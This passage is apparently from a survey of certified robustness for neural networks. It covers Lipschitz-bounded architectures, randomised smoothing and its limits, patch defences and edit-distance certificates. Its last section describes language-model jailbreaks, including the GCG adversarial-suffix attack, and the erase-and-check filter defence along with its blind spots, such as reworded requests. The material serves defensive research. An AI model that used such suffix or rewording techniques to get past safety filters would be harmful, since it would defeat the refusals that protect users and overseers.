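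LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block adds learned position information and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix. It then shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions. Next, it reverses the mixing, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%.

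Some of the CIFAR-10 results below come from models that were also trained on synthetic images generated by diffusion models. AOL is a nearly orthogonal design from 2022.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
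| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only 0.6 points at 36/255 but by 3.4 points at 108/255. At 36/255, generated images add 6.0 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt and 7.7 points to BRONet, so the record of 81.7% is due in large part to the added data.

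The 81.7% is also not comparable with the certified accuracies for l-infinity attackers. An l2 ball needs a radius of 0.435 to contain every change of up to 2/255 per value. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424, so its l2 certificates cover at most that share against this attacker. The standard network trained with MTL-IBP certifies 66.04% against the same attacker, although its clean accuracy is nine points lower than LipNeXt's.

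On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the radii 36/255 and 1. LiResNet, an earlier network, limits its sensitivity with a penalty.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
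| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt beats the best BRONet by half a point of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with 23 times the parameters but no generated images in its training data. At radius 1 it leads by 8.2 points, but over a model about one-fortieth its size. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 64 million parameters to a billion, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points per doubling. Adding layers beyond about 64 did not help further.

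### What more training data buys

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an extreme case. Each input has many large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign is the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to use the large features. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of them, so a classifier that contained the whole table would be perfectly robust. But with 16 large features, 1,024 training examples cover at most 1,024 of the table's 65,536 entries. Any learner can only guess the rest, so its robust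 accuracy is below 51% on average.

Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, the 4 million generated images used for BRONet, 80 times the original 50,000, should have added about 30 points. They added 7.7, so the rule does not carry over to generated images at that scale.

Generated images also work better when they are added to real training images than when they replace them. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that training on generated images alone reduced performance, and suggests that they help mainly because they are easier to classify than real ones. Generated images help against l-infinity attackers too. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), they helped SortNet, a network with limited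 l-infinity sensitivity, reach 41.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, compared with 35.49% for the standard MTL-IBP network.

Prach and Lampert found that these architectures can fit their training images robustly and fail only on new ones, which also casts doubt on limited capacity as the main obstacle. The LipNeXt experiments suggest that whether capacity is the main obstacle depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the model further without extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. On ImageNet, which has far more images, larger models were still improving.

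### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

None of these networks is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Transformers rely on *attention*, which replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights are computed from products of pairs of elements, so changing one element alters the weights on all the others, and the effect is greater when those other elements are larger.

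Suppose an input has three one-number elements, t, s and −s, and the output is their average, weighted in proportion to exp(t·t), exp(t·s) and exp(−t·s). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the average is zero. If t then changes slightly, the average changes by about (1 + 2s²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no constant bounds the sensitivity for every input. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range makes the constant finite, but in this example it still grows with the square of the range.

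Researchers have tried replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as sequences get longer. Other designs replace every component with a version of limited sensitivity, mainly to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The simple mixing steps in some transformer-era designs inspired LipNeXt's shifts, but LipNeXt has no attention. For a standard transformer, the limit on sensitivity has to come from outside the network, for example by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input.

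## Certificates from voting over noisy copies of the input

*Randomised smoothing* limits a classifier's sensitivity without changing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it hardly alters the vote. The proof of robustness depends only on the votes, not on the network's layers or size, so it also covers transformers and networks too large for any verifier to check.

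Lecuyer and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to train the first ImageNet classifier with certificates, but their proof gave radii well below the largest that can be proved from the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that largest radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and most later work builds on their version. Researchers have since adapted smoothing to text, training data and sets of predicted labels.

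### From votes to a radius

Call the network f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every value in the image receives independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is half their range. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 length of about 0.25 × 388 = 97, while a typical certified radius is 0.5.

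Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every input within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The theorem remains true with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, a lower bound p on p_A is enough by itself:

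R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. The simpler form gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. With the same σ, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.53 and the simpler one 0.42. For p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives 0.18, but the simpler one gives no certificate because the top class has less than half the votes.

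### Why the votes cannot justify more

Suppose an attacker changes the image x by δ, which has length r. We know only that f returns class A for at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. The certificate therefore has to hold even for the f that fits this description and loses the most votes for A when the noise is centred on x + δ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, identifies this worst case. It assigns A to the points that are most likely under the original noise relative to the shifted noise, until they add up to a probability of p. For Gaussian noise this relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. It answers A on the near side and another class beyond. Around the moved image, its share of votes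 for A is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.16 from the image. The share for A is 99% at the original image, at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1.0. It can fall to 50% only after a move of 1.16, which is the certified radius.

The flat-boundary classifier is consistent with the vote shares, and an attacker can change its answer just beyond R, so no method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius. Real networks have curved boundaries, and their predictions often hold for some distance beyond R. When Cohen and colleagues attacked correctly certified ImageNet predictions, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of them and within 2R for 53%.

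Later work restated the theorem in terms of sensitivity: the function Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a large number of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
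3. Compute a lower bound p on the candidate's probability that is correct with probability 1 − α, usually 99.9%.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The estimate uses fresh samples because a class may win the first round partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then inflate the estimate. If the candidate receives 99,100 of 100,000 fresh votes, the lower bound is 0.990 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16.

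Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. If the true probability is p, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this equals α, so p = α^(1/n). For α = 0.001, this limits the radius as follows:

| Noisy copies, all voting alike | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
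| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The limit applies even to a network whose answer no attacker could change because it is the same for every input. At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples raises the limit by only about half a σ. Reducing the failure probability α also has little effect. With 100,000 samples, going from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the limit only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

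### What a certificate and a prediction cost

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, with a medium-sized network classifying 100,000 noisy copies. Larger networks take longer per copy. Pruning or compressing the base classifier would speed this up, but *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) points out that it also changes the model, so the old guarantees may not apply.

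A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With σ = 0.25 and 100 copies of each ImageNet photograph, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and got 65% of them right. The classifier abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is far enough ahead. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions without violating the certificate, which applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies. In the example with a radius of 1.16, shifting the input by 1.0 may reduce the share of votes for A to 63%. If all other votes go to one class, A needs at least 67 votes out of 100 to pass the test at α = 0.001, so the classifier abstains nearly four times out of five. With 1,000 copies, it would almost always give the right answer. A system that has to answer under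 attack therefore needs more copies than one that sees only ordinary images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image. However, the theorem requires a true lower bound on the network's own p_A, and an approximation provides one only if its error has a proven limit. The reported accuracies also need independent checking. The method reportedly certifies 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes whose absolute values sum to at most 3 (an l1 attacker), while the best earlier method in the same comparison certifies 29.2%.

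### Removing the noise before classifying

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones badly. At σ = 0.25, their smoothed ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed *denoised smoothing*, which instead puts a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together form a single base classifier.

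Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn from images of the form √a·x + √(1−a)·noise, where a smaller a means more noise. To match this form, the defence multiplies the noisy image x + ε by √a and chooses a so that the variances agree:

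aσ² = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/(1 + σ²).

These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range of 0 to 1. Noise of 0.25 therefore becomes σ = 0.5, which gives a = 0.8.

The defence uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step. The full procedure takes hundreds of steps and produces sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise at each step and produces details that were not in the original and can belong to the wrong class. The single-step estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it evaluated the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once.

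Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images denoised by a model trained only at that level, and 72.3% of those denoised by a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

Carlini and colleagues compiled the ImageNet results up to 2022. PixelDP is Lecuyer and colleagues' original method, MACER trains the network to enlarge its certified radii, and DRT and Boosting combine several networks.

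| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 16.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| MACER (2020) | 57.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Boosting (2022) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
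| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser brought a large gain at small radii but none at large ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at large radii, where the noise leaves very little of the image, the denoiser generates content that was not in the original. Part of the gain comes from the classifier, which was trained on additional images and correctly classifies 88.6% of clean photographs on its own.

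Smoothing certifies far more than networks with limited sensitivity. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing reaches 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' best version certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424. However, LipNeXt needs only one evaluation of the network per certificate, and its certificates have no failure probability. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and classifier together process 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, one certificate takes two minutes and the full test set takes two weeks.

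### One noise level for all images

A larger σ raises the limit on the radius but hides more of the image. At σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, because even 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of at most 3.20 × 0.25 = 0.80. At σ = 1.0 it certifies 13.1% at radius 3.0, but only 50.0% at radius 0.5, and its clean accuracy falls from 82.8% to 60.0%. The usual tables report the result for the best σ at each radius, so a single row can combine results from up to three classifiers, even though anyone who uses the method has to pick one.

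The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each one can invalidate the certificate, because an attacker may be able to change the choice. If the altered image makes the system switch from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.25, the system uses a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate computed at σ = 0.5 does not apply to it.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) proved that the certificate remains valid with a separate noise level σ for each image, as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They ensure this by smoothing twice. A small network, the variance estimator, predicts the best noise level for each image, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Smoothing this network gives its choice a certified radius. The main classifier then votes over copies with the chosen noise, which gives a second radius, and the certificate uses the smaller of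 the two.

Suppose the estimator votes over copies with σ = 1.0 and chooses σ = 0.5 for the main classifier. If the lower bound for the estimator's vote is 0.9, its radius is 1.28. If the main classifier then has a lower bound of 0.99, its radius is 1.16. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16. If the estimator's lower bound were only 0.8, its radius would be 0.84, and so would the final radius. Each vote is allowed half of the total failure probability, so the probability that at least one fails is at most that total, even if the failures are related.

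To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measured the approximate certified radius of each training image at each noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. The training penalises a wrong choice of noise level more heavily when it would greatly reduce the radius. On ImageNet, they compared the method with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest noise level at which it can certify the image. Both adaptive methods in the table include some retraining of their components, while the fixed-noise classifiers use Carlini and colleagues' models unchanged.

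| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which correspond to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing is 8.2 points behind Multiscale. A fixed σ of 0.5, without any retraining, still certifies more images than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, but none at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it is also ahead at every reported radius up to 1.25. Dual smoothing thus lets one system cover a wider range of radii, but loses a few points in the middle of that range. It also takes about 60% longer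 than ordinary smoothing, at 22.6 instead of 14.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

The estimator can also send each image to a network that specialises in the noise level chosen for it. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, better specialists improved the results of the whole system.

### Why l-infinity radii shrink with dimension

The formula for R does not contain the number of values in the image. This is not a serious drawback against l2 attackers because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 photograph into one of 56 × 56 and divides the noise by four. The larger photograph can therefore take four times the σ and get four times the radius. The l2 length of a change that alters every pixel by the same amount is also four times as large in the larger photograph.

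An l-infinity attacker is harder to stop. Changing all d values in an image by ε gives an l2 length of ε√d, so an l2 certificate of radius R covers only ε = R/√d. On CIFAR-10 this can be enough when ε is small. At 2/255 the required radius is 0.435, so the 65.5% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report at radius 0.5 still holds. The MTL-IBP network certifies 66.0% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the best smoothed classifier certifies 8.8% at radius 1.75, compared with 35.5% for MTL-IBP at 8/255.

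On ImageNet, a certificate needs a radius of 6.09 to cover the usual perturbation bound of 4/255. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range of a pixel value.

Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would work against other kinds of attack. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that adding independent noise to each value cannot avoid the problem, whatever distribution the noise has. In their proof, they considered a classifier that uses only the sum of the image's d values. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the sum rises by dε. If the noise on each value has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because positive and negative draws largely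 cancel. The attack therefore moves the sum by ε√d/σ standard deviations, so an ε of around σ/√d is enough to change the vote.

For an l-infinity attacker, their upper bound on the certifiable radius is

( σ / (2√2·√d) ) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ).

For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this bound is 0.0091, or 2.3 steps out of 255. Gaussian noise achieves a radius of 0.0030, or 0.76 steps. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter bound for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, which shows that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible in that family. Uniform noise does worse, because its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

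Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a similar result even for noise that is not independent from pixel to pixel. If a guarantee is to hold for every base classifier, the noisy copies must look nearly the same before and after any change the attacker may make. Otherwise, some base classifier could distinguish the original from the changed input and vote differently. They proved that this requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. Under this condition, smoothing can therefore do little better than the ℓ∞ radius obtained by dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d.

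### Learning more about the base classifier

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. The standard certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, so the worst of them determines the radius. If a certifier also measured the votes under other kinds of noise, it could rule out many of these classifiers and certify a larger radius. The system would still make its predictions with the original noise, so the extra measurements would not reduce its accuracy.

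Ettedgui and colleagues mainly studied noise spread evenly over a ball. With such noise, if the standard certificate is the best possible for an image, the vote share must fall as the ball grows. In tests of three trained models on CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. A better certificate exists for those images, but the test does not measure how much better it is.

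Ettedgui and colleagues also proved that enough different noises can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. The proof divides the space of images into small cubes and measures the vote in each one. Dividing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions into just two parts would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cubes. Two noises are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone with a known tip, but nobody knows this about a real network. They did not build a working certifier, and they list the computation as the main obstacle.

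Extra measurements cannot help if the base classifier is itself fragile. Kumar and colleagues' classifier, which sums the pixel values, has a flat boundary, so the standard certificate is already exact, and an attacker can change the classifier's answer with a tiny step on every pixel. Ettedgui and colleagues' argument therefore helps only to the extent that trained networks differ from this example, and their CIFAR-10 test suggests that trained networks often do. Kumari and colleagues describe another practical attempt, double-sampling smoothing, which adds votes under a second noise distribution. Its designers proved that it can certify l2 radii that grow with √d, which would cancel the division by √d for l-infinity attackers, but it requires more computation.

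### Why the average certified radius misleads

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, where an image with a wrong prediction or an abstention counts as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right for a tenth of the test images, and noise never changes its prediction. With 100,000 noisy samples per image, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.81σ, so the average is 0.381σ. Setting σ to 10 gives an average of 3.81.

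The average also tends to rise more from progress on images that are already easy. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius by 0.38. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 on a hard image produces a certificate where there was none, but adds only 0.13. The average also depends on the number of samples, because a larger sample raises the limit on the radius for near-unanimous images and hardly affects the others. Two research teams that can afford different numbers of samples can therefore report different averages for the same classifier.

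Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had raised the average certified radius while consistently making models less robust on hard images. They then deliberately discarded hard images from training and gave more weight to easy ones, which produced the highest average yet reported on CIFAR-10. They recommend that researchers stop using the average and instead report how p_A is distributed over the test images.

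## Certificates for patches, text and language-model prompts

A sticker on a road sign covers a small part of the image but can change the pixels there completely. Suppose it fills a square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. Some values may change by their full range, so an l-infinity ball large enough to contain the attack also contains every other image. The l2 length of the change can reach √3,072, or about 55, while the usual ImageNet results for smoothing stop at a radius of 3. Certificates for norm balls are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image, changes that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) mention in *Position*.

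A certificate can use measures of change other than a norm, and Brau and colleagues define robustness for any measure of distance. Edits to text require such a measure because a word cannot change by a small numerical amount, such as 0.01. For stickers, researchers limit the area of the patch. For text, they limit the number of tokens (words, word fragments, characters or bytes) that an attacker may insert, delete or substitute.

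### Hiding the patch

PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, works with any image classifier. It assumes an attacker who knows the defence and fully controls the pixels in one square of limited size, anywhere in the image. The defence covers parts of the image with 36 square masks, arranged six by six. If the patch is 32 pixels wide, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. The algorithm then has three steps:

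1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each copy that disagrees with the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the predictions for that copy still agree, return its class.
3. If no dissenting copy passes this test, return the majority class.

The majority can be wrong because most masks leave the patch visible, which is why a single dissenting copy can overrule it.

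To certify a clean test image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier gets it right under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, a mask that hides the patch leaves the same picture as it would have left of the clean image, so the classifier labels that copy correctly and the copies cannot all agree on a wrong class in step 1. A dissenting copy with a wrong class fails step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right class. If the majority is wrong, the copy with the hidden patch is a dissenter that passes step 2, so the algorithm never reaches step 3. The proof involves no sampling and has no failure probability.

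Xiang and colleagues' best results on ImageNet use a vision transformer, which has 84.8% clean accuracy without the defence:

| Area of the square patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 19.7% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on these tests but takes about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks takes 0.08 seconds, but its masks have to be larger, and certified accuracy against a 2% patch falls to 44.3%.

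The designer has to choose the patch size in advance, and the proof fails if the real patch is too large for any mask to cover. Planning for larger patches lowers certified accuracy, to 46.1% for a square of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, a quarter of the image. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On a sample of 500 images, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one 2% square but 45.8% against two separate 1% squares.

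The check also needs a clean image and its true label. The 62.1% is therefore a result on a test set, and a system in use cannot issue such a certificate for a new photograph. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, and still ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single labels.

### Counting edits in files and sentences

The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. "Stop" and "tops" differ in all four positions, but their edit distance is two, because deleting the first letter of "stop" and adding it at the end gives "tops". Edit distance suits malicious software particularly well, because attackers insert bytes into a program file to evade detection, which shifts everything that follows.

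*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to this distance. The method makes many shortened copies of a file by deleting each byte independently with a high probability d, then classifies the copies and takes a vote. Although it only deletes bytes, its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions.

The reason is easiest to see for substitutions. If an attacker replaces r bytes, all of them disappear from a copy with probability dʳ, and the remaining bytes are then the same as they would have been without the attack. At worst, every copy that still contains a replaced byte votes for the wrong class. If a share p of the copies of the original file votes for the right class, the share after the attack is at least

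p − (1 − dʳ).

Huang and colleagues proved that this bound also holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the bound is above 0.5. For d = 0.995 and r = 128, dʳ is 0.526, so p has to be above 0.974. With the same d, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most 138 byte edits.

On Sleipnir2, a collection of harmless and malicious Windows programs, the median certified radius came very close to this limit:

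| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Limit for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

Certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. But 137 bytes is typically only about 0.06% of a file, and four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried made changes much larger than the method can certify. The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. On a second collection, VTFeed, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

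Deleting 99.5% of a 200-character news item would leave one character on average, so short texts need another method. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which limits how much character edits can change a text classifier's output. It uses a convolutional network rather than attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant (the maximum ratio of output change to input change). According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), training divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant. Certifying a text then takes a single evaluation of the network and is about 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, LipsLev certified 38.80% of items against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

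Larger certified radii are not always desirable for text. Huang and colleagues point out that replacing "likes" with "hates" in a sentence changes only one word. A certificate at a radius of one word would require a sentiment classifier to give the original and the edited sentence the same label, so it would be wrong about one of them. Some researchers therefore only allow the attacker to replace words with synonyms.

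### Erase-and-check

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. One well-known attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens that jailbreaks the model when added to the request. The attacker does not have to hide the string from a human reader, so it can be longer than the request.

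Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe before they reach the model. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions of it. To defend against an added suffix of up to 20 tokens, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version as harmful.

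Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P, and an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and the procedure rejects the prompt. This holds for every suffix of up to 20 tokens, so the certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the task, and it recognised all 120 of its test requests.

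The attacker may also put the extra tokens elsewhere, which requires many more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to six may be the attacker's, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | each shortened ending | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | each block removed | 586 |
| Anywhere, separately | each set of tokens removed | 1.27 billion |

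For k separate blocks of up to d tokens in a prompt of n tokens, the number of shortened prompts to check grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking each prompt took 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for up to six separate tokens. They also checked only a random 30% of the prompts with shortened endings, which still caught over 90% of GCG attacks but gives no guarantee.

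The certificate does not correct the filter's own mistakes. Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful requests even without an attack. DistilBERT's perfect score comes from only 120 requests, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%, and those requests came from the same collection as its training examples. The proof also covers only added tokens, so it does not apply when an attacker rewords a request until the filter no longer recognises it as harmful.

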